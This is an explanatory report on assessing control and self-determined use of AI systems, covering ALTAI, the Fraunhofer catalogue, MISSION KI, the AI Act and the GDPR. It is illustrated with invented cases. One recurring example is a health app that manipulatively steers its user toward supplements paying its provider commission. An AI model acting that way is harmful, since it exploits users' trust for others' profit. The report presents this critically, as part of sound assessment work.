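Defaults raise a similar problem because they are often unavoidable. A surgeon describing an operation has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree when told of a 90% survival rate than a 10% death rate. Some defenders of nudging conclude that deliberately choosing the more helpful framing is not manipulative.

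Some influence is inevitable, but that doesn't justify every deliberate use of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on manipulation illustrates this with a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other but aren't entitled to push a rival for a job out of the door.

A default is acceptable if the provider can explain it openly, it serves the user's own aims and it is easy to change. A meal plan that leaves out nuts because Ruth has reported an allergy meets all three requirements. In the invented hiring case, a review screen with "reject" already selected is harder to defend. It saves the recruiters a click but favours one answer to the question they are supposed to consider.

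### Attachment that a user welcomes

*Ethics of Generative AI* (Klenk, 2025) opens with a woman in a café confiding in an old friend that is an AI system. It comforted her when she lost her job, and she turns to it when she is lonely. She appears to value the relationship, so an assessor who relied on her endorsement alone would have no objection.

Two sources give reasons to look further. Buijsman and colleagues report research in which some users of Replika, a companion chatbot, said they could no longer go for a walk without it or had let it replace social contact. *AI-Mediated Self* describes researchers' concern that constant availability encourages emotional dependence and makes human relationships harder to sustain. These findings show what can happen, but do not establish that it has happened to the woman in the café.

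In Klenk's story, the friend became strangely forgetful and shallow for a time, and then this was "fixed". Someone else can change her friend without asking her, and a company could use her attachment to keep her paying.

Attachment should not count as a failure by itself, since people also become attached to novels, pets and football clubs. It becomes a problem if the woman does not understand who controls the system, if the provider exploits her feelings to influence her, or if she wants to stop using it and can't.

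### Use that an employer requires

Danaher warns against portraying people as helpless against AI, because nobody has a legal or moral obligation to use an AI assistant. This is a fair point about Ruth, but it doesn't apply to the recruiters in the invented hiring case, who must use the screening tool to keep their jobs.

When a job requires workers to use an AI tool, having chosen the job may not make their use self-determined. They may have taken the job before the tool arrived, and how freely they can leave depends on what other work they can find. Some may still accept the requirement as reasonable, which Ryan and Deci would count in favour of autonomy. But an assessor can't assume this, and shouldn't record use as voluntary just because nobody has complained.

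Not every requirement is a serious restriction. Laitinen and Sahlgren cite the philosopher Charles Taylor, who contrasts traffic lights with limits on religious freedom. Both interfere with what people do, but having to stop at a red light hardly affects anyone's autonomy. Requiring recruiters to use a spellchecker is similarly trivial, while requiring them to use a particular tool when judging people affects the core of their work.

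Where an employer requires the use of a system, the assessor should look for freedom within that use. The recruiters might be able to form their own opinion before they see the recommendation, disagree with it without giving more justification than they would for agreeing, and report problems without risk. The employer should not take this freedom away by subtler means. Susser and colleagues describe how Uber's app reminded drivers who tried to log off how close they were to an earnings goal. The company did not order them to keep driving, and they may well have recognised the tactic, but it still put pressure on a choice that was meant to be theirs.

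### The objection from paternalism

Autonomy criteria can threaten autonomy. An assessor who tells Ruth that she relies too much on her app, or the woman in the café that she should find human friends, is deciding how another adult should live. Laitinen and Sahlgren hold that even well-meaning paternalism violates adults' self-determination.

The risk depends partly on the theory behind the criteria. Some accounts place no limits on the values an autonomous person may hold (Reath 1998, *Autonomy, ethical*). Others require that the person be able to correct their values by some objective standard, so holding values clearly harmful to their own fulfilment may indicate a lack of autonomy. An assessor who adopted such a standard could fail a product because its users' values did not meet it.

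The criteria should protect the conditions under which people choose, without judging what they choose. An assessor needs no opinion about supplements to check whether Ruth knows about the commission and whether she can cancel her subscription. If she knows all the relevant facts and still buys the supplements, the criterion is met. Assessors can test any proposed criterion by asking whether they could apply it without knowing what the user decided.

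This reply works for most criteria, but it does not make them completely neutral. Laitinen and Sahlgren acknowledge that judgements about autonomy depend on ideas of what is important in human life, as the traffic lights show. Retained competence is the hardest condition to defend, because some people are happy to lose a skill. The condition should therefore cover only the abilities people need to judge whether the system still serves them, and to manage without it where a failure would do serious harm.

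A provider may still want to override a user's choice for the user's own good, for example by having a health app refuse to plan a dangerously strict diet. Laitinen and Sahlgren list four minimum conditions for such interference: the person would otherwise face substantial, preventable harm; the interference is very likely to prevent it; the benefits outweigh the risks; and no less restrictive measure would be enough. A provider that relies on this exception should have to show that it meets all four.

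### Five conditions of self-determined use

An assessor can apply the following conditions to anyone who works with a system. All of them except retained competence also apply to applicants and other affected people.

- **Understanding.** Users can explain in their own words what the system does for them, what it tends to get wrong and whose interests it serves. A correct explanation that most of them cannot follow is not enough, and Cremers and colleagues add that the information must also suit people with special needs.
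- **Real alternatives.** People can reach the same goal in another way, at a cost they can reasonably bear. An applicant who may refuse automated screening only by withdrawing the application has no real alternative. Where an employer requires the system, users can at least reach and act on a different judgement.
- **Absence of manipulation.** The provider can list the ways in which the system influences decisions other than by giving honest reasons, and users who learn about them accept them.
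- **Retained competence.** Users can recognise when they should not rely on the output, and can do without the system where its failure would cause serious harm.
- **Ability to withdraw.** Users can change or end their use without a penalty or repeated attempts to dissuade them, and the system then stops acting on their earlier instructions. If an employer requires the use, they can raise an objection with someone who has the authority to change the requirement.

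## What existing guidelines and assessment schemes ask

Assessors rarely have to write criteria for control and self-determined use from scratch. Expert groups, research institutes and certifiers in Europe have published requirements since 2019, many of which overlap because later ones are partly based on earlier ones. These requirements help assessors identify what to examine, but they are less useful for deciding whether a system is good enough, because a provider can meet most of them by producing the right documents.

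### The European ethics guidelines

Many of the requirements go back to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by the independent High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission had set up in 2018. The first of the guidelines' seven requirements is "human agency and oversight", which the group derives from respect for human autonomy. Under this requirement, AI systems should support people's own decisions, and human oversight should help protect their fundamental rights.

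The group distinguishes three arrangements for oversight:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** people can intervene while developers are designing the system, and they monitor its operation.
- **Human-in-command:** people can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide when and how to use it, or not to use it at all.

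One system can have all three. In the invented hiring case, the recruiters are in the loop because they confirm each rejection. The provider's engineers are on the loop if they monitor the tool's results across all its customers. The head of personnel is in command if she can, for example, forbid using the tool to fill apprenticeships.

Human-in-the-loop requires only that a person *can* intervene, although it sounds like the strictest arrangement. A recruiter who confirms 900 rejections without reading any of the applications still meets that requirement. An assessor can learn from the label where a person is involved, but not what that person achieves. The head of personnel might protect more applicants with one decision about where to use the tool than the recruiters do by approving its results one by one.

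### From requirements to questions

In *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), the High-Level Expert Group on AI turned the seven requirements into questions that organisations answer about their own systems. More than 350 stakeholders took part in the pilot, according to the European Commission's *AI HLEG* (2020). The group recommends answering the questions in a team that includes developers, lawyers, managers and the staff who will work with the system.

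The questions about agency often come in pairs. The first is about a risk, such as whether users might rely on the system too much, and the second is about what the organisation has done to prevent it. Other questions cover emotional attachment, addiction, manipulation, and whether people might not realise that a decision comes from an algorithm. Some questions also cover "subjects", the group's word for affected persons, so the employer in the hiring case would have to consider what the applicants know.

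One of these questions is whether the system could interfere with the user's decision-making in an "unintended and undesirable way", which leaves out intentional interference. In the earlier invented example, Ruth's health app steers her towards the supplements that pay the provider the highest commission, as the provider intends. A separate question about manipulation should cover her case, but only if the provider is willing to call its own business manipulation.

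The oversight questions cover training for the overseers, ways to detect and respond to harmful effects, a "stop button" or procedure for safely aborting an operation, and any special measures for self-learning or autonomous systems. In the hiring case, the employer could have trained the recruiters for an afternoon and the provider could have installed a stop button, so both could answer yes. None of the oversight questions covers how much time overseers have, so the four minutes per application would not come up. There is also no question about how often overseers disagree with the system, or whether they are right when they do.

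ALTAI covers loss of skill under its sixth requirement, which concerns society and the environment. The questions there cover whether the system could de-skill the workforce, what the organisation has done about that risk, and whether it informed and consulted workers and their representatives before introducing the system. Both de-skilling and consultation matter for self-determined use at work, but an assessor who read only the first requirement would miss them.

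The group does not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements. It intends the questions to encourage reflection, and organisations may leave some out or add their own. This makes ALTAI useful for guiding a discussion, but it is a poor test because it sets no standard for how good a measure has to be before the organisation may answer yes.

### How the Fraunhofer catalogue rates the need for protection

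The Fraunhofer catalogue, published in German in 2021 and in English in 2023, is an attempt to be more specific. *AI Assessment Catalog*, Fraunhofer IAIS's introduction to it, describes general guidelines such as the expert group's as often quite abstract, with hardly any concrete requirements for companies. In the first of the catalogue's two phases, the provider or assessor derives objectives from the risks and criteria from the objectives. In the second, they use the measures taken to argue that the system meets the criteria and that the remaining risk is acceptable.

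The first phase of Poretschkin and colleagues' assessment scheme begins with a rating of how much protection the application needs in each of six areas, including autonomy and control. They adapted this step from a German method for IT security. The rating depends on the damage that could result if the application malfunctioned or broke the requirements. For autonomy, the relevant damage is mainly a loss of people's ability to perceive a situation or take action, and physical injury matters only marginally.

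| Protection requirement | When it applies | Examples in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| High | The application strongly influences people's perception or actions over long periods or at an unacceptable level of risk, or it limits their ability to perceive a situation or act | A self-driving vehicle that carries passengers; software that makes university admission decisions without the applicants' knowledge |
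| Medium | The application can strongly influence perception or actions, but only temporarily and at an acceptable risk | An app that records fitness, health and eating habits and makes suggestions; a talking doll that simulates human interaction; a personalised news stream |
| Low | The application has little influence on perception or actions | Software that identifies plants or bird calls; a route planner |

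A low rating ends the examination of autonomy, while a medium or high rating requires the assessor to examine both risk areas in the autonomy chapter. At this stage, the difference between low and medium therefore matters more than the difference between medium and high, and a provider with something to hide has an incentive to argue for a low rating.

The hiring tool is hard to rate because two of the catalogue's examples support different ratings. Poretschkin and colleagues consider software that automatically sets the price of train tickets more dangerous than software that only suggests a price. The hiring tool only makes suggestions, which would favour a medium rating. But it resembles the university admissions software, since it helps decide who gets an opportunity and some applicants do not know about it.

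The rating should be high. The recruiters use the tool every month, so its influence on them is not temporary, and a rejected applicant can do very little about the result. The fact that a recruiter confirms every rejection would justify a lower rating only if the recruiters' checks work, which the assessment has yet to establish.

The admissions example has a similar problem because it includes the university's failure to inform applicants, and informing people is one of the measures the assessor examines later. If the employer could get a lower rating by adding a sentence about the tool to its job advertisements, the assessor might then examine less carefully whether that sentence was enough. It is therefore safer to rate an AI application as if it had no safeguards.

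Ruth's app closely matches the health app in the medium category. However, it has planned her meals for a year and influenced most of her supplement purchases, which fits the description of a high requirement better. The examples are useful starting points, but the assessor should give the general descriptions more weight.

### Dividing the work

The first risk area concerns how people and the application divide the work. The provider begins by analysing which human abilities the application could restrict. For example, a lane-keeping system that does not recognise the orange markings at roadworks could prevent a driver from following a diversion.

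The provider must also describe what would happen if someone shut the application down after people had come to depend on it, and whether those people could take over its tasks at short notice. In the hiring case, the recruiters would have to spread their 60 hours across all 1,200 applications, at three minutes each. They could manage this for a month, though not well, and the employer should know that before promising that anyone can switch the tool off.

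The objectives then state and justify the intended division of tasks. To turn these objectives into criteria, the provider assigns the application to one of four levels of system autonomy and specifies what users must be able to do. Among other things, the provider sets out how far users control the application, how they check its outputs as part of their work, and how they and affected persons can complain.

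Most of the measures are arrangements that the provider has to document. The provider records which groups it consulted about the division of tasks and whether it compared alternative designs. It also describes when users can decline to use the application or correct its decisions, who may override the application, and how supervisors can recognise an error. Finally, it has to explain whether a complaint can force a shutdown or a change to the application, which is demanding because many complaint procedures produce only an apology.

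Poretschkin and colleagues also require scenarios in which someone must switch off all or part of the application to protect people's autonomy or other rights. One of their examples is discrimination that the provider cannot fix immediately. For each scenario, the provider compares what would be lost by shutting the application down with the damage from leaving it on, and states who would shut it down and how to make up for the loss. For the hiring tool, the employer might plan to switch off the recommendations but keep the software that sorts applications by job.

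### Informing and empowering people

The second risk area concerns whether people know enough to use the application properly and by their own choice. The provider analyses how users could operate or supervise it incorrectly, whether they might trust it too much or become attached to it, and on which topics it could manipulate them. The provider must also consider what damage could result if people do not know the application's business model. This requirement would cover the commission on Ruth's supplements, whether or not it counts as manipulation.

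Emotional attachment to an AI system is not necessarily a fault. Poretschkin and colleagues mention Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal that keeps people with dementia company and reduces their stress. Because Paro deliberately appeals to users' feelings, Poretschkin and colleagues want assessors to weigh the good and bad effects carefully.

The criteria cover users' qualifications, what information people receive and how easily they can find it. Users and affected persons should learn, among other things, that the application is in use, how reliable and fair its outputs are, and whether they can turn to a person instead. They should be able to give informed consent to its use or reject it. Providers must justify leaving out any of the listed information. The ways to convey it range from a reference manual to training with a knowledge test. The manual must be reviewed at least once a year.

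In this risk area, the catalogue also deals with automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. Its main remedy is to inform and educate people about the bias. This is sensible, but it doesn't give a recruiter with only four minutes per application more time to check the output.

### What happens to the remaining risk

At the end of each risk area, the provider or assessor compares the measures with the criteria and records any shortfall. An application with a shortfall does not automatically fail. The provider or assessor then collects the remaining risks from both areas and, given the protection requirement, judges them negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable.

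A final step compares all six areas, because improving one can damage another. More transparency, for example, may help attackers. Poretschkin and colleagues accept gaps that stay within reasonable limits if the provider can plausibly show that such a conflict makes them unavoidable.

This flexibility is reasonable, but it makes the assessment depend heavily on what counts as "acceptable". The employer in the hiring case could record that the recruiters have little time, argue that more time would make screening too slow, and call the remaining risk acceptable. The catalogue requires the employer to explain this judgement but sets no numerical limit that would rule it out.

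### More recent schemes

Germany's MISSION KI standard, from November 2025, has a firmer rule for passing. It is voluntary, covers systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold, and is aimed mainly at start-ups and small and medium-sized companies. VDE, a German technical association that took part in the project, announced the standard and an online testing portal in *Verifiable AI quality* (2025).

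The standard draws partly on the Fraunhofer catalogue and also starts by rating the need for protection. The OECD's *MISSION KI* explains that the assessor then breaks each general value down into criteria, indicators and observables, which are the specific points to check. The assessor grades each observable from A to D and combines the grades for each criterion. If the need for protection is high, the criterion requires an A. One of the six values is human supervision and control, which covers both people's capacity to act and their supervision of the system.

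The hiring tool is probably outside the standard's scope, since employment is one of the fields in which the AI Act can classify a system as high-risk. The employer could still use its grading method. If the protection requirement were high, a B for human supervision would be a failing grade, even with an explanation of why the remaining risk was acceptable. A result applies only to the version assessed, and it lapses if the system's purpose changes or someone modifies the system significantly.

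Other recent schemes treat oversight mainly as a means to another goal. VDE's *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, another of the sources for MISSION KI, places "Responsible Human Oversight" under accountability. Bitkom's *Trustworthy & Responsible AI*, a guide that the German digital industry association produced after a workshop in February 2026, has chapters on security, fairness and explainability but none on human agency. Its security chapter recommends meaningful human oversight of high-impact decisions as one way to limit harm. An assessor who followed only that advice would check whether people can stop a dangerous action but might not check whether users had a real choice.

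Certifiers and standards bodies are also working on oversight. TÜV Saarland's *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025), a commercial certifier's list of public requirements, requires providers to monitor the system in operation and keep structured logs for an appropriate period. ISO/IEC 42105, an international standard with guidance on human oversight, had reached the draft stage by November 2025, according to *Informationstechnik* (2025), an entry in the catalogue of the German standards institute DIN.

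The three schemes that deal with agency and oversight separately compare as follows.

| Scheme | Human agency | Human oversight | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI, from the High-Level Expert Group on AI | Awareness of AI use, over-reliance, attachment, addiction, manipulation | Type of oversight, training, detection of harmful effects, stop button | The organisation's own answers | No pass mark |
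| The catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues | Information, consent, alternatives, qualification, complaints | Division of tasks, permission to override, supervision, shutdown | Documentation and described processes | A reasoned judgement of the remaining risk |
| MISSION KI, as the OECD describes it | People's capacity to act | Human supervision | Documents and technical tests in support of grades; outside validation is optional | Pass or fail, depending on the need for protection |

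All three are voluntary. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than a binding law, but carries no penalty if an organisation ignores it. The paper describes a similar approach in Singapore, which has non-binding AI governance tools and issued a framework for AI agents in January 2026.

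### Documents and results

A provider or deployer can meet a documentary criterion by showing a record, such as a plan, a manual or a role description. A performance criterion requires a measured result, such as the share of errors that overseers catch.

In the Fraunhofer catalogue, Poretschkin and colleagues mark whether each requirement needs documentation, a described process or a test report as evidence. The chapter on autonomy and control requires documentation, sometimes together with a process. The fairness chapter also requires a test report where a provider monitors an application's fairness in operation.

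Suppose that in the hiring case, 90 of the 900 recommended rejections in a month are wrong and the recruiters reverse nine of them. The employer has a supervision plan, both recruiters have a training certificate, and the logs show that they opened every application. The employer could satisfy many documentary criteria with these records. But the recruiters have caught only 10% of the errors, and 81 people have wrongly lost a chance at a job.

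MISSION KI's stricter grading may not solve this problem. A pass means that the documented measures appear appropriate for the identified need, and the OECD describes the outcome as a plausibility check. Technical tests can support the grades, but an A for a well-designed supervision process would not show how many errors the supervisors catch. Likewise, when Prabhakar and colleagues compare national AI policies, they do not treat a government's documented commitment as proof of compliance or of any benefit to society.

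Documents are still worth checking, especially for omissions. If they don't state who may switch the hiring tool off, the assessor has found a fault without running a test. Some requirements also have to be checked in documents. For example, a recruiter's authority to reverse a rejection depends on the employer's rules, so a test of her eyesight and judgement would not reveal it.

Many other criteria can become performance criteria with a small change. For example, the assessor can time how long the person on duty takes to stop the tool, instead of asking whether there is a stop button. The catalogue's knowledge tests already come close to being performance criteria, since users could fail them. But a provider may choose a less demanding way to inform people, and a recruiter who can define automation bias in a test may still accept a wrong recommendation.

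### Loss of skill and unclear responsibility

Poretschkin and colleagues expressly exclude two problems from the catalogue: professional use of AI may de-skill people's jobs, and it may no longer be possible to attribute a decision clearly to a human. They consider both to be issues at a higher level than the catalogue.

This is partly right. Employers, training colleges and perhaps legislators should decide whether recruiters in general still need to learn to read applications unaided, and a software company cannot settle that in its technical documentation.

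But both problems also arise in individual systems, where an assessor can examine them. Meaningful human control requires that one person both understands the hiring tool and accepts responsibility for it, and whether this is so depends on the provider and employer. The catalogue's requirement to assign roles and permissions helps, but a role description does not show that anyone understands or accepts the responsibility.

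Skills are also not completely excluded. Poretschkin and colleagues want the provider to examine how far users need to be able to take over the application's tasks if it fails, and how far they can, including in the long term. They also warn that dependence on an application could make it impossible in practice to shut it down. An assessor can use this passage to examine whether the recruiters can still judge a job application without a recommendation. The passage does not cover a gradual loss of skill after which they can still do the work, but less well.

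### Why the schemes leave so much open

The main argument for the catalogue is that criteria must fit each application. Poretschkin and colleagues avoid fixed thresholds because a figure that suits one application would be too strict or too lenient for another. Software that reads handwriting to suggest word completions can make mistakes that would be unacceptable in software that verifies signatures on contracts. Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, extend this approach to applications built on general-purpose models. They argue that an application's requirements follow from its purpose, not its technology, and that each application needs its own tests.

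This is a good argument against prescribing one error rate for every kind of oversight, but it doesn't rule out measuring oversight. In the fairness chapter, the provider chooses and justifies a suitable measure and a target range, then has to test whether the application stays within that range. The same method would work for human control. The provider of the hiring tool and the employer could propose the share of wrong rejections that recruiters must catch, and an assessor could challenge the figure if it was too low.

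A second defence of documentation is that it makes later testing possible, because the assessor can compare what the tool does with a written statement of what it should do. If the employer has recorded that foreign vocational certificates count, it cannot later claim that rejecting people who hold them was always its policy. Documentation also lets the assessor assess a system before it goes into operation, when there are no real decisions to measure.

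Poretschkin and colleagues expect some of this testing. They say that assessors can run their own tests instead of relying on the developer's, which gives the result a higher level of assurance. An assessment of a system in operation should also check whether the processes for handling later changes exist and work. However, a provider can complete the autonomy chapter without any such test, and a provider that suspects its overseers are performing badly has little reason to commission one.

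Assessors can therefore keep the catalogue's structure and also require measured results where a failure would do the most harm. For the hiring tool, they could keep the supervision plan and set a minimum share of wrong rejections that recruiters must reverse within their normal working hours.

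## What the law requires of human involvement

The law binds providers, unlike a voluntary scheme. The two most relevant laws in the European Union are the AI Act, which regulates how people oversee high-risk systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that software makes on its own. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the Union and has since rewritten the part about automated decisions. A system that breaks any of these rules should fail an assessment, whatever its other merits. But compliance is weaker evidence that a system should pass, because none of the rules sets how many wrong outputs overseers have to catch.

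### Article 14: what the provider must make possible

*Article 14* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, sets out the rules on human oversight of high-risk systems. These rules mainly concern the provider.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Effectiveness is the article's most demanding requirement, and the Act does not define it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess such a requirement. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa also require human involvement in automated decisions, but in less specific terms.

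The purpose of oversight under paragraph 2 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. In the invented hiring case, the right most obviously at stake is freedom from discrimination. The paragraph also covers misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. A company that sells screening software to busy employers can foresee that some recruiters will approve rejections without reading the applications, so it can't design the tool only for careful recruiters.

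Under paragraph 3, oversight must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the software company could make the tool show each application before the recommendation, and could state in the instructions how long a proper review takes.

Paragraph 4 lists five things that overseers must be in a position to do.

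| Point | Ability | Example from the invented hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it and notice when something is wrong | A recruiter knows that the tool handles career gaps badly and notices a sudden rise in rejections |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | A recruiter knows that she may agree with the tool too readily |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | A recruiter knows whether a score of 40 is a probability or a place in a ranking |
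| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A recruiter can put a rejected applicant back into consideration |
| (e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state | A recruiter can pause the tool without losing the applications in the queue |

A provider can satisfy point (d) by including a working button, even if nobody ever presses it, and might argue that a warning on the login screen is enough for point (b).

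That argument is weak, because paragraph 1 would then add nothing. The five abilities are better read as necessary for effective oversight but not sufficient. Providers can reply that paragraph 4 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate". No court has yet settled how much that qualification allows.

Paragraph 5 is stricter, but applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum. An assessor can check compliance by counting confirmations. The Act contains no similar rule for hiring, so only one of the employer's two recruiters needs to look at each rejection.

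### Article 26: what the deployer must provide

*Article 26*, also in the European Commission's edition, sets out the deployer's duties. The employer must follow the provider's instructions for using the tool and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the tool and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to believe the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

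Article 26 does not mention time. An assessor can count time as part of the "necessary support", but the employer could point to another paragraph that leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when implementing the provider's oversight measures.

The employer's compliance therefore depends heavily on the instructions for use. If they call for ten minutes per rejection, reviewing 900 rejections would take 150 hours a month. The two recruiters have only 60, so the employer would be breaking the instructions and therefore Article 26. If the instructions don't mention review time, the employer has a better defence, and the assessor should record the omission as the provider's fault.

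Providers and deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, have a separate duty concerning their staff's AI literacy. Until July 2026, they had to ensure that staff knew enough. Since then, they have only had to take measures that support AI literacy, and under the European Union's amended text they need not guarantee any particular level. An attendance list for a training course may now satisfy this duty, but it would not show that a recruiter has the competence Article 26 requires of an overseer.

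Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before exposing workers to a high-risk system. It is unclear whether this covers the recruiters, who use the tool but are not its subject. Their claim to be informed would be much stronger if the tool recorded how often each of them disagreed with it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, confirms that countries may still give workers more protection, so the assessor must also check national employment law.

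### When the duties begin

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems, including the hiring tool, that are high-risk because of their field of use, as listed in Annex III. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, under the laws in Annex I. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

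For systems already on the market, the change may be more than a delay. The Act will apply to their operators only if someone significantly changes the system's design on or after the relevant date. According to the recitals, a system counts as already on the market once the first unit of its type and model is there. If the software company lawfully sells one copy of the hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to new customers without meeting the high-risk requirements. Whether retraining the tool on new hiring decisions counts as a significant change is likely to be disputed. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

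An assessor should therefore ask when the first copy of the system was sold and how the system has changed since. Even if the law does not yet require compliance with Article 14, the employer can make it a condition of purchase.

### The missing standard for oversight

Technical standards are supposed to turn "effectively" into something that engineers can build and assessors can check. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard as harmonised, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding legal requirement. One such standard took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work. The standard for human oversight is still a draft.

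The German edition of that draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. Its published table of contents lists one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. Other clauses cover how quickly overseers must react, what happens when they are overloaded, and what to do when nobody could intervene in real time. If the final version keeps the clause on testing, a provider that follows the standard will have to test for automation bias as well as display any warning about it.

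Until then, assessors can use national guidance such as the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. The guideline offers practical recommendations, and AESIA intends to update it as the standards develop.

### A human in the process does not change the risk class

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, providers can't avoid these duties by having a person confirm every output. The legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) quotes the guidelines as saying that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The classification depends on the provider's intended use for the system, so having a recruiter confirm its outputs doesn't change it. Mondaq (2026) explains in its summary that the law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight can't also exempt a system from being classed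 as high-risk.

The Act exempts some systems in the listed fields, for example if they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a human assessment. The exemptions do not cover systems that profile people. The software company's tool does this by evaluating applicants from their personal data, so it is not exempt even if it only prepares the recruiters' decision. Data Protection Report also lists job-matching and ranking tools among the Commission's examples of high-risk systems. Software that only extracts information from CVs can qualify for an exemption, but its provider must document the reasons and register the software.

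Dividing the tool into parts would not help either. According to Mondaq, a module that scores applicants and another that turns the scores into recommendations count as one system under the draft guidelines.

An employer can become a provider without intending to. If a manager sets up a general-purpose AI assistant to sift CVs, the employer has given it a high-risk purpose and may take on the provider's duties, including those in Article 14. The European Commission considers it insufficient for a seller of such an assistant to exclude high-risk uses in its terms of service if its advertising or examples promote those uses.

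The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They were still a draft on 13 August 2026, when Kowalski (2026), a lawyer, advised companies to base their preparations on them anyway. That seems sensible on this point, since the Commission's argument follows closely from the Act's definition of intended purpose.

### When a decision is "solely automated"

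Data protection law already applies to the hiring tool. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A recital gives the example of online recruiting without any human intervention.

There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Consent is doubtful in hiring, because an applicant who refuses may lose the chance of a job. The contract exception is more promising for employers. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software to draw up a shortlist. The employer in the invented case, with 1,200 applications a month and two recruiters, would find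 it harder to show necessity. In November 2025, the Commission proposed loosening this exception, so an assessor should check the current wording.

Employers usually reply that Article 22 does not apply to them because a person makes the decision. The Court of Justice dealt with a similar defence on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score estimating how likely someone was to repay a loan, and the bank refused the loan. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency disclosed the score and outlined its method, but would not reveal how it weighted the individual factors. It argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

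The Court disagreed and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, nobody would have to explain the decision, because the agency would deny having made one and the bank would not know how the agency had arrived at the score.

SCHUFA calculated scores as its own business, while the software company in the hiring case probably processes applications on the employer's behalf, which would make the employer answerable for the automated decision. But the Court's reasoning still undermines the defence that a recruiter clicked "confirm".

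The Court set no percentage for "strongly". In the invented case, the recruiters accept 891 of the 900 recommended rejections, or 99%. That rate alone proves little, because careful recruiters would agree just as often with an almost perfect tool. But 90 of the recommendations were wrong, and the recruiters missed 81 of them. For those 81 applicants, the tool's recommendation decided the result, and the employer would struggle to argue that the recruiters had made a decision.

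The Dutch data protection authority issued guidance on this problem in July 2025. It wants human intervention to make a real contribution to the decision, and it considers the people involved, the technology and its design, the work process and the organisation's governance. Time pressure, unclear roles and missing information can undermine a reviewer who has the formal power to disagree. Under this approach, four minutes per application and a screen with "reject" already selected would count against the employer, even if its rules gave the recruiters full authority.

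### "Meaningful human involvement" in UK law

On 5 February 2026, new Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR, as Erskine-Fox (2026) explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Under the new articles, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Article 22 prohibited most such decisions, but the new articles generally allow them if the organisation provides safeguards. Tighter limits apply where sensitive data, such as health information, is involved.

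The phrase resembles "meaningful human control", but it covers less. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, people can control a system in advance through its design. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, does not count design work as involvement in a decision. According to Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, the regulator explains in its draft guidance that designers do their work before there is a real case to decide, so they cannot directly influence a specific outcome. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control and still make solely automated decisions.

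For example, an employer that uses a filter to reject applicants who lack a legally required licence controls the filter fully by writing the rule, but nobody looks at the individual applications. Under the draft guidance, a system that applies a rule already set by a person does not make a "decision", so UK employers could probably use the filter without the special safeguards. The wording of Article 22 of the EU's GDPR contains no such exception, so an employer there would be safer relying on the contract exception or having someone check the rejections. The filter may fall outside the AI Act, since the European Commission notes that not every automated decision-making system meets the Act's definition of an AI system.

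For a review to be meaningful under the draft guidance, the reviewer should be trained and qualified to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* adds that the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. A recruiter who checks a sample of rejections after the emails have gone out may help improve the tool, but has not taken part in those decisions.

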